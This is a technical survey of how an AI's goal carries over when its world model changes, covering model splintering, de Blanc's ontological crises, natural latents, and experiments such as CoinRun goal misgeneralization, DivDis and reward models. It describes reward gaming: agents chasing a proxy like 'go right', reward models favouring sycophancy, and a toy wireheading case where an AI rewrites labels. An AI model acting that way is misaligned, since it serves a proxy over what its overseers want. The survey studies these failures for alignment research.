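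Armstrong proposed L to measure the severity of an ontological crisis, a change in the basic kinds of thing an agent believes in. L combines differences in predictions with the probability of the situations where they differ. It can therefore be low because two theories nearly agree, or because they disagree only in rare situations.

Mass illustrates the risk that L will be small even when two models disagree sharply about rare cases. Suppose a laboratory crashes pairs of 1 kg bodies together and weighs the resulting lumps. One collision in a thousand happens at 0.6c and the rest are slow. The scale reads either 2 or 2.5 kg and is wrong 1% of the time. For a fast collision, Newton's theory gives a 99% chance of reading 2 kg, while relativity gives a 99% chance of reading 2.5 kg. If we link environments with the same speed and the same reading, L is 2 × 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.002. If half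 the collisions were fast, L would be 0.98.

An agent that wants more mass on the scale and controls the accelerator could cause that increase by itself, so a low L before it starts is no evidence that its goal is safe. The splintering score S is better suited to judging that, because it accounts for what the agent could achieve.

L also depends on how we link the theories. If we link every fast collision in one theory to every fast collision in the other, whatever the reading, L falls to zero, because the theories then only have to agree on how often fast collisions happen, and they do. They still contradict each other about mass, but L no longer reflects this.

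Armstrong acknowledged that L ignores how different the two sets of features are. He suggested measuring this indirectly with a generalised form of mutual information, which compares the uncertainty of the features taken separately with their uncertainty taken together:

I = Σ H(Q_f) − H(Q),

where H is entropy in bits and Q_f is the distribution of a single feature f. His example is a gas with PV = T, where pressure and volume each take whole values from 1 to 4 and all 16 combinations are equally likely. Pressure and volume have 2 bits each, temperature has about 3.08, and the whole model has 4, so I is also about 3.08. Listing temperature a second time under another name adds a further 3.08 bits, although the model contains no new information. As a measure of how much a way of seeing the world has changed, this is still a rough one, because giving old quantities new names can double it.

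### Rogers's objection

The category theorist Morgan Rogers examined the framework in May 2022, hoping to use category theory to prove results about model splintering. Rogers thought the models were well chosen. For example, Q records only what a model predicts, so two sets of equations with the same predictions give the same model, and nobody has to choose a notation for the equations. The morphisms were the obstacle, because Armstrong had offered several definitions and Rogers was certain that none was yet right.

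The main complaint was that two environments are either linked or not, while the models contain relationships that hold only with some probability. Rogers argued that this mismatch is why the underlying model is not unique, and proposed dropping relations. A morphism would instead be a joint distribution over the features of both models, from which one could recover Q and Q∗. In the colour and shape example, the training and general environments would then correctly be two different morphisms.

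Rogers thought the links were harder to interpret when the models disagree, because it is unclear what it means for environments to be compatible across contradictory theories. The failed update was evidence that the weaker conditions didn't describe the kind of change that matters. Some of these conditions also refer to the probability of a single environment, which is zero if the environment specifies an exact value of a continuous quantity such as temperature.

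The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy is incomplete. Rogers pointed out that we may be unable to recover Q and Q∗ from a partial distribution. Also, any two complete models have a joint distribution, however badly they conflict, because we can always treat them as independent. That distribution would pair Newtonian fast collisions that read 2 kg with relativistic ones that read 2.5 kg. To express the contradiction, we have to specify which pairs are incompatible, so we still need the relation.

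Chaining is also harder, because knowing how colour goes with texture and how texture goes with shape doesn't determine how colour goes with shape. Combining two joint distributions requires an extra rule, such as assuming that colour and shape are independent once we know the texture. Updates also remain a problem, because going from 0.4 rubes and 0.6 bleggs to certainty about a rube would mean pairing the old bleggs with the new rube.

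Rogers hoped that a settled definition would lead to theorems proving that some ways of updating a model are safe, or that others can't be. No such definition seems to have followed. Armstrong has added nothing to his sequence on generalised models since 2021, and he doesn't appear to have published a reply. He never relied heavily on the mathematics. In *Generalised models as a category*, he said he was "not fully sold on category theory", though he later told a reader that the exercise had helped him see how general relations could connect models. The scoring method in *Reward splintering for AI design* doesn't need an agreed definition of a morphism.

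## Two other rules for carrying a concept into a new model

Armstrong's method is to collect the reasonable ways of extending a goal and check whether they disagree. An older proposal picks a single translation by finding the closest match between how the two models behave. A more recent proposal sets out conditions under which a concept must have a counterpart in any other model that makes the same predictions.

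*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent represents temperature as the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so it has no way to evaluate the new states. De Blanc rejected defining the goal on sensor readings instead, which are only a proxy for what people want.

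### Matching states by how they behave

De Blanc's procedure works on finite-state models in which the agent can't see the current state. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. A matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states under action x, and a matrix A holds the probability of each reading in each state.

The old model, O₀, has a utility U for every state. The new one, O₁, has different states but the same actions and possible readings. A map φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the average of the old ones:

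U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U(t), summed over the old states t.

φ can link one new state to several old ones, as in Armstrong's later category version, but φ also gives each link a probability.

To choose φ, de Blanc added a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. (Despite its name, it need not be a true inverse.) Each model should then be able to stand in for the other. For example, we can predict an action's result in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying the action there, and translating the result back. The procedure compares:

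- T₁ˣ with φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, and T₀ˣ with φT₁ˣφ⁻¹, for every action x;
- A₁ with A₀φ, and A₀ with A₁φ⁻¹.

It measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds them all up, and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total. (The paper's displayed formula has an extra map in the sensor terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible, but its text describes the comparisons above.)

De Blanc wanted the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, so his method does not use the names of the states. He also wanted the map to be nearly one-to-one when the models are nearly the same. He expected them to be similar because both describe the same reality.

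### A corridor with an extra square

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the old utilities are 0, 0, 0 and 1. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several local optima, maps that no small change improves, and he reported the best map from ten runs. The table shows that map and the utilities it gives. The last two columns apply the same map to two goals that de Blanc didn't consider.

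| New square | Corresponding old square | Right end | One step from the right end | One point per step from the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, which is what most people would expect.

The match between the two models is far from perfect. Suppose the agent steps right from new square 2 to new square 3. In the translation, it starts in old square 2 and moves to old square 3. The second map then puts it in new square 3 with probability 0.283 and in new square 4 with probability 0.715, so the wrong square gets the higher probability. Some errors of this kind are unavoidable, because the old model has only four squares to represent the new model's five.

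One critic objected that this way of translating can turn a smooth utility function into one that rises in jumps. Suppose an agent gets one point for each position it moves along a line numbered 0 to 9, then learns that each position is really ten smaller ones. If φ maps new positions 10 to 19 to old position 1, they all have a utility of 1, and the agent gains the next point all at once when it moves from 19 to 20. Probabilities in φ can make the jumps smaller, as the 1.5 for the middle square shows, but de Blanc's criterion doesn't require smoothness.

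The critic suggested requiring only that the new positions have the right utility on average, and using a prior that favours smooth, symmetrical or simple utility functions to choose among the possibilities. On the line, position x could then have a utility of (x − 4.5)/10, which averages 1 over positions 10 to 19.

This would also help with honour, where Armstrong's exact condition forces an AI to value a fraud with a good name as highly as an honest man. If only the average had to stay at 1, the AI could value the 8 frauds at 0 and the 72 honest men at 1.11 each, but it could also value the honest men at 0 and the frauds at 10 each. The choice depends on the prior, which has to come from people's meta-preferences.

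### An answer for every state

De Blanc's rule almost always returns an answer, because every new state must correspond to some mixture of old ones. The rule is therefore poor at detecting unclear goals, as the example of the hospital's ventilated patient shows.

Suppose the old model has the states "alive" and "dead", with utilities of 1 and 0, and the new model has the states "healthy", "ventilated" and "dead". Suppose also that patients stay in the same state whatever the program does. If the program's only sensor is a heart monitor, a ventilated patient produces the reading that the old model predicts for "alive", so the best map sends "ventilated" to "alive", with a utility of 1. If the only sensor is a brain monitor, the best map sends "ventilated" to "dead", with a utility of 0. The program gets a definite answer in both cases, but that answer depends on which monitor the hospital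 has.

With both monitors, the patient produces a combination of readings to which the old model assigns zero probability in every state. The total mismatch is then infinite for every pair of maps, so the rule can't rank them. A program could treat this as a warning, but a fever higher than the old model allows would trigger the same warning.

Suppose the old model does allow the combination, as a monitoring error that is equally unlikely in living and dead patients. Two maps then tie for best, one giving the ventilated patient a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0. De Blanc's program kept only one best map, so its result would depend on where its search started. Keeping all the best maps and comparing their utilities would give the program something close to Armstrong's test for splintering.

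Ties can also cause trouble when there is no ambiguity. Suppose both models contain cylinders of oxygen and nitrogen, which respond to the program's actions in the same way and give the same reading on its pressure gauge. Because the rule doesn't use names, a map that swaps the gases and one that leaves them alone both have a total mismatch of zero. The translation could therefore turn a goal of getting oxygen into a goal of getting nitrogen, even though the program's model hadn't changed.

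De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. He also suggested a different approach, in which a single model has utilities for only some of its states and the agent generalises to the rest. This is close to the problem Armstrong took up nine years later.

### Concepts that other models must contain

An agent may not need to translate a whole model if it can show that one particular concept will survive. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when this is possible. A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observables and Λ a latent. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

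- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, neither observable gives any more information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either observable is enough to work out Λ.

The approximate version of redundancy requires the remaining uncertainty about Λ given either variable, H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), to be at most ε bits. For example, any sizeable region of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and distant regions have almost nothing else in common.

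Suppose Alice and Bob have different models that give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is natural. Bob's only has to satisfy mediation, so it can contain far more detail than hers. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's. Bob's latent must contain anything the two observables share, since otherwise they would still be related once we knew his latent. We can work out Alice's latent from either observable, so it is one of the things they share.

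They also proved the converse. Alice can have a guarantee that covers every latent Bob could choose only if her latent is redundant, meaning that she can work it out from each observable alone. This is because Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since either one trivially explains how the two are related.

If Alice is an agent's old model and Bob is its new one, the theorem partly answers de Blanc's puzzle about temperature. If the new quantum model predicts the readings of thermometers at two ends of a room as the old classical model did, and explains why the readings agree, then it contains the old temperature in some form, even if it has no atoms.

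### Flipping a coin 2,000 times

Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly.

Let Λ′ be the median of the first batch, which is the side that came up more often. The second batch nearly always has the same majority. There is real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which covers 6% of the possible values. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. The theorem's bound is twice this error, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

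The bias itself is only approximately natural, because no finite batch determines it exactly. A follow-up post, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), calculates how much a second batch of die rolls adds to what the first reveals about the bias. The second batch halves the variance of the estimate, which adds ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, of information. This gain stays roughly the same however long both batches are. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from one batch, but the rounded value no longer accounts for quite everything the batches share.

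### Which valued concepts qualify

Many physical goals are about quantities that leave the same trace in many places, such as the temperature of a room or the weight of a parcel, and these are the best candidates.

Honour is harder because the result depends on which observables we choose. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are what two neighbours say about a man. Both know his reputation, and their opinions may have little else in common, so it is roughly a natural latent. His integrity isn't, because a successful fraud would deceive both neighbours. But if X₁ and X₂ are his private accounts from two different years, each set shows whether he cheats, so honesty in business is a good candidate for a natural latent. The conditions favour whichever concept both observables reveal, so someone who knows what the town values still has to choose the observables.

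Happiness probably fails redundancy with any ordinary instruments. A person's feelings may explain why smiles and survey answers usually agree, but neither is enough to determine how the person feels. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work made the same general point that people often care about things typical sensors can't determine.

In the hospital example, heartbeat and brain activity always agree among the 90 patients covered by the old goal, so "alive" is an exact natural latent over the two monitors' readings. It stops being one when we include the ten ventilated patients, because the heart monitor then leaves an average of 0.45 bits of uncertainty about brain activity, and the brain monitor leaves 0.19 bits about heartbeat. An agent could use this rise from zero as an alarm, but a faulty monitor would produce a similar rise, so the alarm doesn't show whether the goal has become unclear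 or an instrument has broken.

The guarantee doesn't help with the ventilated patients either, because it requires both models to give the same probabilities for the readings. The old model gives a heartbeat without brain activity a probability of zero, and the new one gives it 0.1. The concept "alive" carries over for the patients the old model already covered, but its meaning was not in doubt for them.

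### When the conditions hold only roughly

Exact natural latents are rare. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026), from the same series as the post about the die, describes two observers who receive the same random bit, which is an exact natural latent. If the second observer's bit is replaced with a fresh random one 1% of the time, the two bits still share 0.955 bits of information, but only a constant can be worked out with certainty from each bit alone. Practical uses therefore depend on approximate natural latents.

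The approximate theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but its conclusion can fail when the two models' predictions differ slightly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample. A million random bits enter a channel and a million come out. One agent is almost certain that the channel copies its input, and the other that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either agent's mind. By the usual measure, this is a small difference for a system of this size. But the first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, and the second agent's is empty.

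Some readers thought this was right, since the two agents have very different beliefs about the channel. One compared it to a short paper reporting a decisive experiment, which can change how neuroscientists describe the whole brain. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it makes the guarantee hard to use across a scientific discovery. New theories usually replace old ones because they make different predictions, as relativity does for fast bodies.

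A partial repair, added to the post in July 2024, constructs each agent's latent by a fixed method, redrawing each variable given all the others. This limits how far the two latents can differ, but the limit weakens as the number of variables grows, and the post calls it mediocre.

### Comparing the three rules

| | Armstrong | de Blanc | Wentworth and Lorell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes as given | A reward on the old environments, a richer model, the map q and a standard of simplicity | A utility for every old state, and two finite models with the same actions and readings | Two models with the same predictions for two observables, each with a latent that satisfies mediation |
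| Maps | New environments to old ones, but only those that count as old cases | Every new state to a mixture of old states, and every old state to a mixture of new ones | Values of the new model's latent to values of the old one's |
| Gives one answer when | The natural refactorings agree within the accepted margin | One pair of maps is better than all others | The old latent also satisfies redundancy |
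| Can signal several answers | Yes, when natural refactorings disagree | Only if the program looks for ties and compares their utilities | No, but a loss of redundancy shows that the guarantee has lapsed |
| Ventilated patient | 1 under the heartbeat rule, 0 under the brain rule | 1 with a heart monitor, 0 with a brain monitor | No guarantee |

Only Armstrong's rule depends on the goal. De Blanc's best maps would be the same whatever the old utilities were, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't involve utilities at all. Both can therefore lose a difference that matters to people but has little effect on predictions, such as the one between oxygen and nitrogen. Armstrong's rule can also lose it if q merges the gases, but people can correct q.

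Natural latents might help Armstrong's approach choose between sets of features, such as texture and "matching" (whether an object has the usual texture for its colour) in the factory example. If X₁ and X₂ are touch readings from two sides of an object, texture meets the redundancy condition and "matching" doesn't, which is a reason to prefer texture.

This help is limited because Wentworth and Lorell also showed that any two natural latents over the same observables contain the same information. If each reading came from a camera that registered both colour and texture, the natural latent would be the pair of them. "Colour and matching" describes that pair equally well, so the conditions would favour neither set of features.

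## Image and game experiments in which two features are separated on purpose

To apply Armstrong's rule, a program needs several candidate goals to compare. The examples so far supplied these as phrases, such as "count red" and "count cubes". A neural network that learns from pictures starts with pixels and labels, and normally learns a single rule. Several research groups have studied which rule it learns, and whether it can learn more than one, by building tasks in which two features coincide in every labelled case but differ in others.

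| Task | Features | Labelled or rewarded cases | Cases added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| HappyFaces, pictures of faces | Expression and written word | Smile with "HAPPY", no smile with "SAD" | All four combinations |
| Waterbirds-CC, pictures of birds | Type of bird and background | Waterbird on water, landbird on land | All four combinations |
| CoinRun, a platform game | Place of the coin and right-hand end of the level | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere |
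| A maze with coloured shapes | Colour and shape | Yellow line | Yellow gem and red line |

The second column lists the features in F that matter, the third the matched environments, E∗₀, and the last the wider environments of E∗. All the tasks resemble the factory example, where the program trained on red cubes and blue eggs and was then given a red egg.

### A smile and a word

In 2022 Aligned AI, a company where Armstrong and Gorman worked, released the HappyFaces benchmark. Each picture shows a face with either "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. Entrants receive a labelled set, in which the word always matches the expression, and an unlabelled set that includes some mismatches. An algorithm must use both sets to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word.

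Armstrong told AXRP that the pictures were a toy model of wireheading. An AI rewarded based on such labels might later gain the ability to change the text and then produce unsmiling faces with "HAPPY" written on them.

The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on a set where all four combinations are equally common. A score of 0.75 is easy to reach, because two classifiers that both classify by the word get every word right and half the expressions. Aligned AI reported 0.925 for its own method when only 10% of the unlabelled pictures were mismatched, and an average of 0.903 as this share varied from 0 to 30%. It had not yet published the method, so outsiders could not reproduce the figures.

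As with colour and shape in the factory, four short rules fit the labelled cases: "smiling", "says HAPPY", either one, or both together. The benchmark gives credit only for the first two. Armstrong acknowledged to AXRP that choosing those two was "a human judgment of what features are important".

One reader suggested a more general approach, in which an algorithm sorts the unlabelled pictures into four clusters, uses the labelled set to identify two of them, and then tries different labels for the other two. This would produce all four rules if the clusters matched the combinations of expression and word, but the pictures could just as well cluster by hair colour or lighting.

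### Training a network to learn two rules

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, published a method, DivDis, that shows how a network can produce rival refactorings. It uses one network with several output layers, or heads, each of which makes its own classification. The method has four steps:

1. **Fit the labels.** Training penalises every head for its errors on the labelled pictures. Each head therefore comes close to the old reward on the old cases, which is the condition R∗ ≈ R∘q.
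2. **Separate the heads.** On the unlabelled pictures, training penalises each pair of heads for the mutual information between their answers, that is, for how much one head's answer reveals about the other's.
3. **Keep the answers balanced.** An optional penalty stops a head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label, which would share no information with any other head but would be useless.
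4. **Ask for a few labels.** The program ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads disagree, asks a person to label the top few, and keeps the head with the most correct answers.

The second step penalises the information shared between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures. Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because a head that reversed all of another's answers would disagree with it everywhere while still using the same feature. Suppose all four combinations of expression and word are equally common. Two heads that both classify by the word share one bit of information, and so do a head that classifies by the word and one that always gives the opposite answer. A head that classifies by the word and one that classifies by the expression share none, so that pair receives the lowest penalty.

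The result of this calculation depends on how many pictures are mismatched. If only 10% are, you can usually predict the expression from the word, and perfect classifiers for the two share 0.53 bits of information. The penalty then pushes the heads to disagree about more pictures than they should. Aligned AI found that DivDis worked best when about half the unlabelled pictures were mismatched, as the calculation would suggest. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, another method that trains classifiers to differ. The performance of both methods depended heavily on how the two features were mixed in the unlabelled data, and neither was best for every mixture.

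Lee and colleagues' clearest test used Waterbirds-CC, which they made by removing every labelled waterbird on land and every labelled landbird on water from an existing bird benchmark. They measured each classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

| Method, with two heads or two networks | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two networks trained separately | 34.8% |
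| The same two networks, with labels used to choose between them | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Extra labels hardly helped the separate networks, because a person can only choose between rules that training has already produced. When the heads did differ, a few labels were enough, and DivDis with 4 labels from the wider set did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

In another test, each example paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle, with zeros always beside cars and ones beside trucks. Once these pairings were broken up, existing methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis was right more than 75% of the time. A single label was enough to choose the better head. Lee and colleagues also showed that a person could sometimes choose without any new label by looking at a map of which part of the picture each head relied on, since one head used the digit and the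 other used the vehicle.

DivDis was less successful on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the unwanted correlation was strong but not complete. When the researchers could use group labels to adjust the settings, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT, an earlier method. Without those labels, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

Lee and colleagues also describe a case in which two features coincided without anyone arranging it. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier could score well by detecting the drain, and then miss the disease in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. The two features are the disease and the drain, and the wider environments are the untreated patients.

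### Running past the coin

An agent that has learned the wrong goal can act on it for a long time, whereas a wrong label on a picture is a single error. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game that tests whether agents can cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left and must avoid monsters and other obstacles on its way to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, and collecting it ends the level.

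In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. "Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn.

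An agent that runs to the right will sometimes touch the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would have hit an invisible coin, as a baseline. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than the baseline predicted, so some of their successes may not have been accidents.

The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to reach the wall rather than to go right. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward each situation will bring, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. In 950 images, the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to the critic's estimates. One round of training had therefore produced two different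 extensions of the reward in the same agent, neither involving the coin.

The maze experiment is the closest to Armstrong's colours and shapes. An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked its path. Langosco and colleagues called this a failure only on the assumption that the designer wanted lines, since the same behaviour would be correct if the designer wanted yellow things.

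A different maze shows that the two goals need not coincide exactly. The agent received a reward for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. "Collect keys" was never an exact refactoring of the reward, but it was close enough to work in training.

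Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun failure and found that spreading coins evenly over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze task, where an agent trained with cheese near the upper right corner kept using location as a guide until the region that could contain cheese was quite large.

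This remedy, like a supervisor's labels for red eggs, adds cases to the training data that would otherwise be new, so the rule "go right" no longer fits the data. It works well when the designer knows which feature to vary, but in the chest X-ray example that knowledge was missing.

### Aligned AI's attempt to correct the goal

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the agent in *CoinRun* without giving it rewards in the new levels. They first trained a standard agent for 200 million steps with the coin at the right-hand end. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right and saving images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for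 getting the coin.

A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the candidates. For the other agent, ACE selected two images, one that scored highly under each candidate, and a person chose the image with the coin. This agent then trained for 100,000 more steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels and compared them with a simple program that moved right at random and sometimes jumped.

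| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the simple program |
|---|---|---|
| Simple right-moving program | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| Agent with the person's choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The best agent's behaviour supports the figures. In a level where the standard agent passed the coin and jumped against the far wall indefinitely, the best agent turned back for the coin.

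Armstrong and colleagues described the improvement as more than fourfold, from 3.63 to 16.20. The success rate rose by about 12.6 percentage points, and the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of the levels. They gave no result for an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so we can't tell how many of these misses came from pursuing the wrong goal and how many from lack of skill. The best agent had also practised in the new levels, while the standard agent had not. Practice at running right would probably not teach an agent to turn back, but a control group would have shown whether it did. The scores can't be compared directly with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

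The paper's abstract stresses that ACE uses no new reward information. This is true of the prudent agent, but the best agent depended on a person choosing between two candidates. That choice provided a small amount of information about the reward, although it came from outside the game. One choice was enough because there were only two candidates. Selecting one of the factory's 16,384 yes-or-no rules would take at least 14 such choices.

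A reader of the company's announcement argued that any AI capable of scientific research would notice that both goals fit, then run an experiment to separate them. It probably would notice, but the new levels give no reward, so it would still have to ask, as the factory program does about a red egg.

It is also easy to be prudent in this game. An agent can touch the far wall and then go back for the coin, so one policy can often satisfy both candidates, and Armstrong's splintering score S would be low. Averaging the candidates is riskier when they conflict.

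The main weakness of the result is that ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how ACE arrived at the two candidate goals. By contrast, Lee and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues released their code. Aligned AI, which owned the method, also designed the test and reported the scores. The company suggested that ACE could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralization, but one game with two candidate goals is very little evidence for that.

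### Agents and language models since 2025

Later work has looked for training methods that prevent the wrong goal from forming. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers regret, the difference between the best reward possible in a level and the reward the agent earns there. Suppose the coin is worth one point and lies away from the right-hand end in one level out of a thousand. An agent that always misses it there loses only 0.001 points on average, so ordinary training does little to correct it. But its regret in that level is a full point, so training that minimises the worst regret concentrates on such levels.

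The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can persist when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, though they did not always find the policy the theory requires. The designer still has to supply a source of levels that can separate the two goals and a way to score those levels.

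Other researchers have tried to predict how a goal will generalise. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found regular relationships between how a fine-tuned language model behaves in its training domain and how it behaves in another. For each pair of domains, the relationship was largely the same across model families and sizes when training updated the whole network. Updating only the last three layers could preserve what the model learned in the training domain without carrying unsafe behaviour into the other. However, researchers need data from both domains before they can find such a relationship.

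*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes an experiment with the same structure in text, using restaurant reviews. The training set keeps positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that don't, and leaves out the other two combinations. A model trained on these 4,038 reviews learned to predict a positive opinion whenever ambiance came up. The researchers held back 4,279 counter-examples for the test.

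No general solution has emerged. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes language models' generalisation beyond their training tasks as fragile, with "no robust techniques to ensure it". The paper predicts that control will become harder as models get better at telling training tasks from real ones.

### Reward models and coinciding cues

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. Good answers may also tend to be longer or more agreeable, and the reward model can learn to score those qualities instead. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, tried to counter this by training a decoder to reconstruct the intent of a question from an answer. A long or flattering answer that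 would suit any question contains little information about that intent. The decoder picked the shorter and less sycophantic of the candidate answers with 87.7% accuracy.

Unlike the smile and the word, such cues match the label only some of the time. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers added a sycophantic opening to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If they chose the answers independently, only the preferred answer has the opening in 64% of pairs, only the rejected answer has it in 4%, and both or neither have it in the remaining 32%. A reward model that scores answers with the opening higher is right in 94% of the pairs where only one answer has it. This rule is an approximate refactoring at best, but it is short and easy to learn.

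*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that standard methods improved only slightly with more comparisons, because the extra comparisons reinforced their reliance on the wrong features. A method that also learned from people's stated reasons kept improving, which is a good reason to ask people why they made a choice, as with the merchant and the fraud.

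*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a reward model that adds up points for named behaviours, much like Armstrong's weighted mixes of red, smooth, cubic and dark. The language model Gemma compared answers using the constitution for Claude, Anthropic's language model. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to Gemma's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers then required weights to be zero or more for desirable behaviours and zero or less for undesirable ones. A similar requirement in the factory would exclude the rule that subtracts a point for every red object. This method requires someone to name and classify the behaviours first.

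Another remedy uses ties, which are pairs of answers without a winner. If a long answer and a short one tie, length alone is probably not what people want. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) tests this idea with shortcuts that match the true quality in training, then either become independent of it or run opposite to it. Testing all three settings is more informative than testing one, because a rule that ignores a shortcut should do about equally well in each.

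*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) describes the method closest to DivDis, but this method keeps its rival rules instead of choosing one. It trains many reward heads, then gives more weight to those that best fit a few labelled examples from the new setting, with no further training. If the examples show that users want short answers, the heads that favour short answers gain weight. An error in one label does less harm than it would if the system had to choose a single head.

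All of these systems must also choose which examples to have labelled. A common approach is to choose those on which a single model is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that this fails when the model has learned a coinciding cue, because the model is then confident about the cases it gets wrong. A classifier that reads the word would confidently label an unsmiling face with "HAPPY" on it as happy, so the system would request a label for a picture with smudged writing instead. A second head that used the expression would disagree about the unsmiling face and reveal the problem, which is a strong reason to generate rival rules before choosing examples to label.

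### What the designers supplied

In the image and game experiments, the designers knew which features would separate. They usually used two, and often told the algorithm to find exactly two. HappyFaces and Aligned AI's CoinRun test contain no case where the right number of goals is one, so they can't show how often a method would raise a false alarm. They also don't show what would happen with hundreds of features that had coincided by chance. DivDis did cover the possible rules when Lee and colleagues gave it 20 heads, but on a toy problem whose inputs were points on a plane.

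The algorithms that produced rival rules also had unlabelled examples in which the two features were separated. Aligned AI hoped eventually to detect such a separation from a single image, but these algorithms still needed a collection of them. A hospital program, for example, might have to decide what to do about its first ventilated patient before it had seen a second.

The experiments use several parts of the framework: old cases with known rewards, a wider set of environments, and different rules that fit the old cases but give different answers on the new ones. DivDis and ACE also show that a program can use these differences to choose a useful question.

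These experiments don't test the choice of refinement map. The labelled set determines which cases are old, its labels are assumed to be right, and no image corresponds to the fraud with a good name.

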